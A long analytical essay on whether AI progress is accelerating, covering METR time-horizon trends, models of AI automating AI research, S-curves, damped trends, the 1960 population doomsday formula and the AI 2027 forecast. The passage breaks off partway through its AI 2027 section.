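| Cause of the speed-up | Next doublings take | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years |
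|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 7 months each | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| Lasting increase in inputs | 4 months each | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Progress speeds up progress (q = 0.9) | 3.6 months, then 3.2, then 2.9 | 14-fold | 1,400-fold |

It can be hard to tell a one-off gain from a lasting increase in inputs. If a company normally trains each year's model with four times the computing power of the last, it needs that growth just to keep doublings coming at the same pace. A single extra fourfold increase brings a later gain forward. The pace rises for good only if computing power keeps growing faster than before. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Steady growth at that rate is a reason to expect continued progress, but not acceleration.

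### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Much of the speed-up since 2024 coincides with a change in how companies train their models. After pretraining a language model to predict text, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. It links both to reasoning models, but the match with the ECI is loose, because OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model, five months later, in September.

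Reinforcement learning may have sped up progress only temporarily, because it started from so little computing power. Suppose it uses 1% of a company's training computation, and the company increases the computation for reinforcement learning 20-fold every year while the total grows fourfold. The share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. A third year at that rate would take it to 125%, so the growth has to slow before the year ends. Once reinforcement learning uses all the training computation, it can grow no faster than the total, which means 2 doublings a year instead of 4.3.

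*METR Time Horizons*, a response to METR's January 2026 revision, predicts for this reason that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If the horizon doubles every four months for a year and a half and then every seven months again, it ends up 1.9 doublings ahead of the old trend, and every later milestone arrives about 13 months early. If the faster pace lasted, the lead would keep growing.

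The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, but it could still come in 2027. The boost may also have faded already and another source of progress replaced it, since the measured pace combines all sources.

### Greenblatt's review in August 2025

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, faced this choice between explanations shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. Earlier in 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might bring very fast progress, with a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and even at the pace of 2025, reaching eight hours would take another eight months.

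The doubling time had nevertheless shortened from about 210 days to 135. Greenblatt noted that the figures also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, followed by a pace closer to the old one. For the next two years, Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days, roughly halfway between the 135 days implied by a lasting speed-up and the around 210 implied by a one-off gain.

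Greenblatt also lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, from around 25% to 15%. One reason was that Greenblatt saw only about a 25% chance of AI systems completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. To reach that point, the length of tasks they could complete would have had to double every 96 days on average.

At 170 days per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 15 hours by late November 2026 and 40 hours in July 2027. METR reportedly measured a working-week horizon on its new tasks in November, almost eight months earlier than that pace implied. The doubling time was about 110 days, much closer to 96 than to 170. The single-jump explanation, which pulled the forecast towards the old pace, has since done poorly, though Greenblatt's reading of the data was reasonable given that only four months had passed since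 o3 at the time.

### "6 months of progress in only 2"

In April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Todd wrote that it appeared to be "6 months of progress in only 2" on Anthropic's internal index. An outside estimate gave it about 161 on the public ECI, which is on trend, though a reader pointed out under the article that this estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores. The two results can both be right, because the internal index compares Mythos only with Anthropic's earlier models, while the public one also includes OpenAI's and Google's. Progress may have looked faster on the internal index because Anthropic was catching up with those companies.

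Todd considered four explanations, each with its own forecast:

| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals | The old pace |
| An unusually large increase in training computation | The old pace, from a higher level |
| General skills that help with tasks of any length | Further acceleration on tests of long tasks |
| AI making Anthropic's researchers far more productive | Further acceleration in AI research as a whole |

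Todd found the first two the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests the model was about five times as large. A company can't increase model size that much every two months.

The argument for general skills is that a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. The same reader objected that a junior software developer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks still can't lead a large project for a year. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show how quickly AI systems will acquire the additional skills that long projects require.

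Todd rejected the fourth explanation because the productivity gains were too small to triple the pace, as making six months of progress in two would require. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Greenblatt put the real labour uplift at about 1.6 times. Because progress also needs computing power, Todd estimated that an uplift of that size would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a real fourfold uplift would less than double the pace. Besides, the models that helped researchers build Mythos were earlier and weaker.

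### How Todd's indicators turned out

Todd listed Mythos's time horizon at an 80% success rate among five things to watch over the next three months. It should have been about six hours if the jump was real. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, this was less disappointing than it seemed, because METR had tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's index scores came from the version it launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests. With Anthropic's revised scores, the predicted horizon for the launch version was 4.6 hours.

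Even the lower figure, 3 hours 6 minutes, was a large step up from Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon Todd put at roughly one hour. The increase is 1.6 doublings, which would take more than six months at a doubling time of four months. The test therefore gave some support for a jump, though a smaller one than Todd had described, and it could not show what caused it.

Another indicator was whether the next one or two major models would also be above trend on the ECI. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the company's old trend, but it was less capable than Mythos and came out only nine days later. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place on the public index in June with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. The index had risen from 130 to 150 between June 2024 and August 2025, or about 17 points a year. It then rose 11 points by June 2026, or about 13 a year.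 Comparing single models is crude, but these figures show no sign that the pace tripled across the industry.

Better estimates of labour uplift, another item on the list, did appear. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the wording of the questions. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR instead started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that total output rose by a factor of √8, or 2.8. Kwa (2026) warned that AI may use more lines for the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, the uplift falls to 2.1. Others at METR disagreed with the analysis.

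*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in November METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Todd's fourth explanation was therefore probably wrong for Mythos but became more plausible within months.

The remaining indicators, revenue and the price of computing power, are less useful for finding the cause. Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year once the company could no longer take customers from OpenAI. If it did, that would show that demand had accelerated, but not why. The price of renting AI chips had usually fallen by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months. Prices would rise if AI systems became valuable as researchers, but also if many more customers used them for ordinary programming.

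### When progress speeds up research

A model of the feedback between AI and AI research needs two relations. Output, here the efficiency of AI software, rises with cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort spent so far. Whenever cumulative effort doubles, output doubles r times:

output ∝ (cumulative effort)^r

The exponent r is called the returns to research. In the other relation, effort rises with output because AI systems do the research. If their efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many of them.

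For output to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor k = 2^(1/r). If it starts at 100, it has to reach 100k for the first doubling and 100k² for the second. The additional work is 100(k − 1) for the first and 100k(k − 1) for the second, so each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing it. The shortening factor is therefore

q = k/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

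| r | Work compared with the previous doubling | q | Next three doublings after one of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 | 61, 122 and 243 days |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 | 41, 55 and 74 days |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 30, 30 and 30 days |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 | 22, 15 and 11 days |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 | 19, 12 and 8 days |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula leads to a singularity. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, even though AI does all the research and keeps improving.

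Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on what happens once AI fully automates AI research, illustrates both cases with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months there are two systems. If each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and under the formula efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

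Slow progress in this sense can still be dramatic. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, the first five doublings take about 300 days, so software would become roughly 30 times as efficient in less than a year.

The formula for q assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. In practice they duplicate one another's efforts. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* allows for this in its equation for the growth rate of efficiency A:

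growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

E is the research effort at a given time and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers add to the work of others. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If effort is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises when λ is greater than β, which again means r is above 1. Duplication of work (a lower λ) doesn't change this threshold, but for a given r it weakens the acceleration, because q becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). With r at 2, q is 0.71 when λ is 1 and 0.84 when λ is 0.5.

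### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. If efficiency doubles every nine months while cumulative effort doubles every 18, r is 2. Forethought relies largely on such estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.15 |
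| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Chess has the best data. Whenever developers change Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, they estimate the gain in Elo rating. Epoch AI converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran. The standard error of the estimated r is 0.15, so r could still be slightly above 1.

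For the other four fields, Epoch AI had only one figure for the average rate of improvement, and it measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. It started from a wide range of possible values and used that figure to narrow it. The results remain very uncertain. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which corresponds to a q between 1.19 and 0.67, so each doubling could take 19% longer than the last or 33% less time.

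Forethought adds a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Their median efficiency rose by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4. Comparing doublings instead of percentages gives 3.6. Forethought advises particular caution with this estimate.

Forethought then adjusts the estimates by judgement. Improvements beyond better training algorithms, such as better prompting or faster ways of running a model, could raise r by up to a factor of 2. New abilities that efficiency figures miss could double it again. These adjustments give a range of about 1 to 4. But past researchers also had more computing power every year, so Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a case without that growth.

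The final range runs from doublings that each take twice as long as the last to doublings that each take 29% less time. Its proportional midpoint is exactly 1, the value at which doubling times stay constant. Forethought considers an explosion at least decently likely, but the numbers alone give little reason to think it more or less likely than not. Epoch AI, which gives most weight to the evidence from chess, doesn't see strong evidence for a singularity driven by software alone.

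### What slows the feedback

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Economists often describe production from two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which in this case is

effort = labour^a · computing power^(1 − a)

If labour grows m-fold and computing power stays the same, effort grows by a factor of m^a. Todd converts a 1.6-fold labour uplift into 1.2-fold progress, which corresponds to an a of about 0.4. Kwa cites Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55, under which labour must grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace.

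The limit on computing power changes the shortening factor to

q = 2^(1/r − a)

because a doubling of output now raises effort by only 2^a instead of 2. The doublings get shorter only if r is greater than 1/a. When a is 0.5, r has to be above 2. Forethought's lower range for fixed hardware amounts to much the same correction, so a forecaster should apply one or the other, not both.

Even a feedback too weak for this can raise the pace. Suppose computing power keeps growing steadily and adds one doubling of output a year. The better AI systems do more research, which adds r·a further doublings. Those improve the systems again and add (r·a)² more, and so on. As long as r·a is below 1, the sum is

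1 + r·a + (r·a)² + … = 1/(1 − r·a)

With r at 1 and a at 0.5, the pace doubles and then stays at that level, so the right long-run forecast is a constant pace even though AI is speeding up its own development. A doubled pace alone therefore doesn't show that the doublings will keep getting shorter.

Some parts of the work may not speed up. If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 days takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster. Researchers then spend 71% of their time on the part that didn't change. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would go only five times faster. A Cobb-Douglas function has no such ceiling.

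*State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that a large part of AI research belongs in that slow remainder. Researchers examine data, develop intuitions and start large training runs on a hunch, none of which resembles a programming test with a clear score. The essay also doubts that companies will let AI systems use scarce computing power freely, since most of that power goes into fairly reliable improvements to the next model.

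In a comment under the essay, Greenblatt replied that the forecasts of very large speed-ups already assume this. Automating only the programming gives a moderate speed-up, about threefold in Greenblatt's view. The larger figures apply to AI systems that are better than people at all of AI research, including its messy parts. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long such systems will take to build, and much less about what they could do.

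Forethought sees several ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. They could also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some algorithms may only work, or only become worth finding, at a larger scale. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at comparable rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas.

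Long training runs are another obstacle to acceleration, since companies have often trained their largest models for months. In Forethought's example, software becomes 30 times more efficient, and the company uses the gain to train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. If every run is shorter than the last, training delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. But each run will take as long as before if companies always use the whole gain to train larger models.

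Finally, ideas get harder to find. Interconnects cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one more difficult. For the American economy as a whole, Epoch AI quotes an estimate of r of only about 0.32. If AI research had the same r, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. But r already includes this effect, because it measures how much more effort each doubling needs. Lowering a forecast based on a measured r because ideas are getting harder to find would therefore count the effect twice.

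### Davidson's three stages

On 12 November 2026, a week after METR's report on Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies such feedback loops, asked what the new evidence implied for each stage of the loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

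The stages fit into the formula for q. Let s be the number of times research labour doubles when output doubles once. Then

q = 2^(1/r − a·s)

and doublings get shorter if s·a·r is greater than 1. A strong stage can therefore make up for a weak one. With r at 1.4 and a at 0.5, s must be above 1.43, which means that research labour has to grow at least 2.7-fold with each doubling of output.

Davidson changed his mind most about how strongly gains in capability increase research labour. A moderate rise in the ECI had recently brought a large increase in quality-adjusted research labour, so the effect was much stronger than he had thought.

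He raised his estimate of the step from labour to total effort only slightly. Some economists hold that whichever input grows more slowly sets the pace. At Anthropic, labour had accelerated and computing power had not, yet progress had become about twice as fast. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strictest bottleneck views, but not a limit that takes effect later, which he had always found more plausible. Two formulas show why the evidence can't separate them. One is a Cobb-Douglas function with a at 0.5. The other, (0.5 · m^(−0.5) + 0.5)^(−2), has a ceiling of 4 however much labour grows:

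| Labour multiplied by (m) | Effort without a ceiling | Effort with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

Up to a fourfold increase in labour, the two formulas differ by less than the uncertainty in any estimate of uplift. At a hundredfold increase, one gives three times as much effort as the other. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR reported no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far. This is some evidence against an early limit, but it comes from the range in which both formulas give nearly the same result. Davidson adds that progress could slow if it depends on algorithms that emerge only at larger scales of training.

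Davidson thinks the step from effort to capability is a little stronger than he had believed. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without much more research. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this step instead, since something must explain the faster progress. But a temporary rise in the returns to research could also explain it, if reinforcement learning gave a one-off gain from a small base. The feedback loop depends on returns staying high.

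Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, which he says could still go either way. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

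## Trends that slow down

World population is the clearest case of a formula for accelerating growth that fitted the past well and then failed. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* under which the population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, the population was around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

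### The population forecast of 1960

The formula is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the date in years. Von Foerster's group fitted its constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical deviation of about 7%. The end date had an error of 5.5 years either way, and the exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

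Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles each time the number of years left before the end date halves. Starting from 1960, the first doubling takes 34 years, the second 17 and the third 8. This is the running club secretary's rule with q = 0.5, applied to doublings instead of members.

The group expected this because people communicate and cooperate. Crowding slows the growth of most species, because their members compete for food and space, but a larger human population might cope better with its problems, so its growth rate might rise with its size. The feedback between AI and AI research has the same form.

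The table compares the formula with population milestones from Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023).

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 billion | 0.60 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |

In 1987 the formula's forecast was, if anything, too low. That year Stuart Umpleby published an article in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also quotes, says the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

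But the growth rate had peaked three decades earlier, at 2.3% a year in 1963, and has since fallen to 0.9%. By 1987 the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, which the world had never reached. The population total still looked right because rapid growth in the 1960s had pushed it above the formula's curve. Anyone who compared only the total with the formula would have noticed the failure about 30 years late.

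Population growth slowed because families had fewer children. Better health had first cut the death rate while birth rates stayed high, so the population grew unusually fast until birth rates fell too. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) notes that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. IISD, a research institute, reports that births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in the UN's 2024 figures.

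The article by von Foerster's group called for cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, which is close to what happened. The group did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, describes the article as tongue-in-cheek and says that von Foerster wanted people to control population growth before the planet's limits did.

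The formula's critics were not much better at predicting when it would fail. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a report in Science on their objections. Demographers correctly pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but the formula doesn't break that limit until mid-2025, at about 120 billion people. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, but it held for the next three decades.

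A constant-pace forecast would have done far better over the whole period. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, when the formula's growth rate was 1.5% a year. Keeping that rate fixed gives 8.0 billion in 2026. The forecast's accuracy is partly luck, since the real rate was first higher and then lower. Using the peak rate of 2.3% gives 13.5 billion, which is 60% too high but still a possible population.

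### Damped trends

A forecaster who expects a trend to weaken, but doesn't know when, can let the pace fade gradually. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) proposed such a method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. The forecast for h periods ahead is

level + (f + f² + … + f^h) · pace

where f is a number below 1. With f at 0.8, the next period brings 80% of the latest pace, the one after it 64%, and so on. The running club has 300 members and gained 100 last year, so its forecasts are:

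| Years ahead | Constant pace | Damped, f = 0.9 | Damped, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 390 | 380 |
| 2 | 500 | 471 | 444 |
| 5 | 800 | 669 | 569 |
| 10 | 1,300 | 886 | 657 |
| Eventually | no limit | 1,200 | 700 |

The sum in brackets is the same kind of series as in the secretary's rule, but here the gains shrink instead of the waits. However long the trend continues, the total gain is therefore at most f/(1 − f) times the latest pace.

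When the trend is measured on a logarithmic scale, that limit can still be very high. For example, a time horizon of 40 hours that has been doubling every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, would reach about 400 hours after one year and 4,100 after two if the pace stayed constant. With f at 0.8 per year, it would reach about 250 hours after one year and 1,100 after two, and would approach a limit of about 200 years of full-time work.

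Gardner and McKenzie added f to Holt's method, which estimates the level and the pace from past values and gives recent ones more weight. A computer then chooses the f that would have forecast the past best, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess it. An f of 1 gives a constant-pace forecast, and an f of 0 gives the "same level" forecast. *Why the damped trend works* (2011) finds that fitting the method usually leads to one of its special cases, and suggests that this flexibility explains much of its success.

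Much of the evidence for that success comes from the M forecasting competitions, named after Spyros Makridakis. The organisers withhold the latest values of many real series and compare how well different methods predict them. On the 1,001 series of the first competition, Gardner and McKenzie found that damped trends gave more accurate forecasts than linear trends, especially far ahead. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, the average percentage error was 12.7% with a damped trend, 13.8% with Holt's undamped trend, 13.6% with a seasonally adjusted "same level" forecast and 11.4% with the winning method.

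Extending the recent pace was therefore slightly worse than assuming no change, though it did better on the competition's other main measure. Damping the trend reduced its error by about a twelfth.

These results only partly apply to technology. Gardner recalls developing the method because forecasts of demand for repair parts were too high and left warehouses with excess stock. Demand for a part often rises for a while and then falls back. Most series in the competitions come from business, finance, economics and demography, and few of them grow a hundredfold, as the time horizon has. The competitions also looked at most six years ahead for yearly data and 18 months for monthly data. The effect of noise does apply to technology, because a forecaster in any field who mistakes a random rise for a trend will forecast too much growth.

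AI progress in 2026 offers a small test of damped trends. The longest time horizon was five hours in late November 2025. If it had kept doubling every 3.5 months, as it did in 2025, it would have reached 54 hours a year later. A damped trend gives 42 hours with f at 0.9 and 33 hours with f at 0.8. METR reportedly measured about 40 hours. The damped forecasts were slightly closer, but the constant-pace forecast missed by only 0.4 doublings, which is less than the typical error of a single reading.

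### Why early data can't show the ceiling

A damped trend slows from the first period, whereas an S-curve can look exponential for a long time before it levels off. The most common S-curve is the logistic:

Y = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

C is the ceiling, k the initial growth rate and m the date at which Y reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately C · e^(k(t − m)). Doubling C and moving m later by one doubling time then gives nearly the same values.

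The three curves below start at 1 and at first double about once a year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years the lowest curve is only about 7% below the highest, while a reading of the time horizon is typically off by 0.6 doublings, or about 50%. A logistic curve doesn't fall that far behind the exponential until it reaches a third of its ceiling, when only one and a half doublings remain before the ceiling. Several readings together would make the slowdown detectable somewhat earlier, but not by much if they share the same errors.

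The pace of a logistic curve is k · Y · (1 − Y/C). In raw units, it rises until Y reaches half of the ceiling C, the inflection point, and then falls. In an example with a ceiling of 100, the yearly gains in years 5 to 8 are 10.5, 14.8, 17.1 and 15.7, and the curve passes 50 in year 7. On a logarithmic scale, the pace is k · (1 − Y/C), which falls from the start. A quantity whose doubling time is getting shorter is therefore not following a single logistic curve, at least not yet.

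World population shows the same difference between scales. Its growth rate peaked in 1963, but the number of people added per year kept rising until 1990, when, according to StatisticsTimes, it reached almost 94 million. UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The world passed half that number, 5.15 billion, around 1989. Yearly additions therefore peaked close to the halfway point, but nobody could have used this in 1990 without already knowing the maximum population.

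### An S-curve for the time horizon

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted S-curves to METR's data on the 15 AI systems that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They found an inflection point that had already passed, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had earlier tried an S-curve and found one far in the future.

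The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But this comparison favours the S-curve, as they acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest systems account for almost all of the total because their horizons are longest. Missing a horizon of 160 minutes by 10% adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a two-minute horizon by a factor of five adds only 64.

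The date of the inflection point also limits how high the curve can go. The curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and two months later GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Since the curve passes close to the data, its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, was already slightly above that. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came to 12 hours after a correction. METR's revised tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same adjustment would lift the ceiling to about seven hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 began below that, at 5.3 hours, so that result alone didn't rule the curve out, but the 40 hours reported in November did.

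Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here "base" stands for the abilities of the underlying language model and "reasoning" for the gains from training it to work through problems at length. Each part follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base part and June 2026 for the reasoning part. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

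This forecast did better than the single curve but was probably also too low. Each part can at most double after its inflection point, so the plateau can't exceed four times the level of June 2026. Extending METR's seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives about six hours for that month, which puts the plateau below 25 hours, or 38 on the revised tasks. The measured horizon had already reached about that limit in November, with no sign of a plateau.

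Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and wrote that progress would level off only if no new breakthrough came. Because they didn't define a breakthrough in advance, faster progress can't refute this claim, since a breakthrough may have caused it.

### "It must level off" doesn't say when

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential trend ends eventually, but objects to people treating this as a reason to expect the end now. He gives two other examples of forecasters damping a trend too early. UN demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in some countries would soon level off, but the rates kept falling. Successive editions of the World Energy Outlook predicted that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing.

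A trend can also outlast the technology behind it. Alexander attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of engines, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

Ge and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this. If several technologies multiply one another's effects, and each follows an S-curve that begins at a different time, their combined effect keeps growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point. Suppose each technique improves performance tenfold over three years, and a new one arrives every three years. Performance then grows tenfold every three years for as long as new techniques arrive. If one fails to arrive, growth stops within three years, but until it stops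 the record looks as steady as it would if new techniques were going to keep arriving.

So the disagreement is more about whether to expect another technique than about S-curves. Alexander's first answer is to study the process. For example, an engineer could have worked out the limits of a jet engine, and an economist could have judged whether anyone would fund its successor. For AI, this means estimating how long companies can keep building data centres and finding new training methods.

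### How long a trend has already lasted

For cases of complete ignorance, Alexander proposes Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we are unlikely to be looking at a trend just before its end. If the present is a random moment in the life of a trend that is a years old, the chance that it lasts at least x more years is

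a / (a + x)

Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%. It has an even chance of lasting another seven years, and a 25% chance of lasting another 21. (The average is no use here, because under this formula it is infinite.)

For the population forecast, Lindy's Law implied only a 33/1,993, or 1.7%, chance of a break by 1993, because in 1960 the trend had already lasted at least 1,960 years. One unlikely failure doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but the rule also implied a 97% chance that the trend would last beyond November 2026, which was impossible because the formula becomes infinite then. Lindy's Law therefore can't apply to a trend with a finite-time singularity, or to any other trend that would soon break a known limit.

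The forecast was better for transatlantic liners. By 1907, their crossing times had been falling for 69 years, since the Great Western, which implied an even chance that they would keep improving until at least 1976. The last record came in 1952, well within the forecast's normal range.

The result also depends on what counts as the trend. The faster doubling of the time horizon began in 2024, so it is about two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within the next two years. A trend can also end because progress speeds up, as the seven-month doubling trend that began in 2019 did.

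Alexander's rule resembles a damped trend more than it may seem. Suppose that progress continues at its present pace until the trend ends and then stops completely. The expected progress over the next H years, counted in years at the present pace, is the area under the curve a/(a + x):

a · ln((a + H)/a)

| Years ahead | Trend 7 years old | Damped, f = 0.9 | Trend 2 years old | Damped, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
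| 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 3.77 | 3.69 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 6.21 | 5.86 | 3.58 | 3.57 |

Someone who applies Lindy's Law to the seven-year trend should therefore forecast about 7% less progress next year than the recent pace implies, and about 19% less for a two-year trend. These figures are averages of two outcomes: the trend probably continues at full pace all year, but it may stop partway through.

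## The AI 2027 forecast of ever shorter doublings

AI 2027, the best-known forecast of AI progress, allows for each doubling of the time horizon to arrive sooner than the one before, whereas in a damped trend each gain is smaller than the last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first weeks. In the story, a leading company's AI surpasses the company's best programmers in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the calculations behind that date in *Timelines Forecast*.

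### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

The simpler of two methods extends METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of working time. Lifland estimated 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. They chose 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and the 3.5 months it had found since 2024.

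Jurkovic and Lifland were unsure whether later doublings would take as long as earlier ones, so they gave each possibility a probability. With a working year of 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's threshold is 10 doublings away and Lifland's is 16.3. The last two columns show how long those doublings take.

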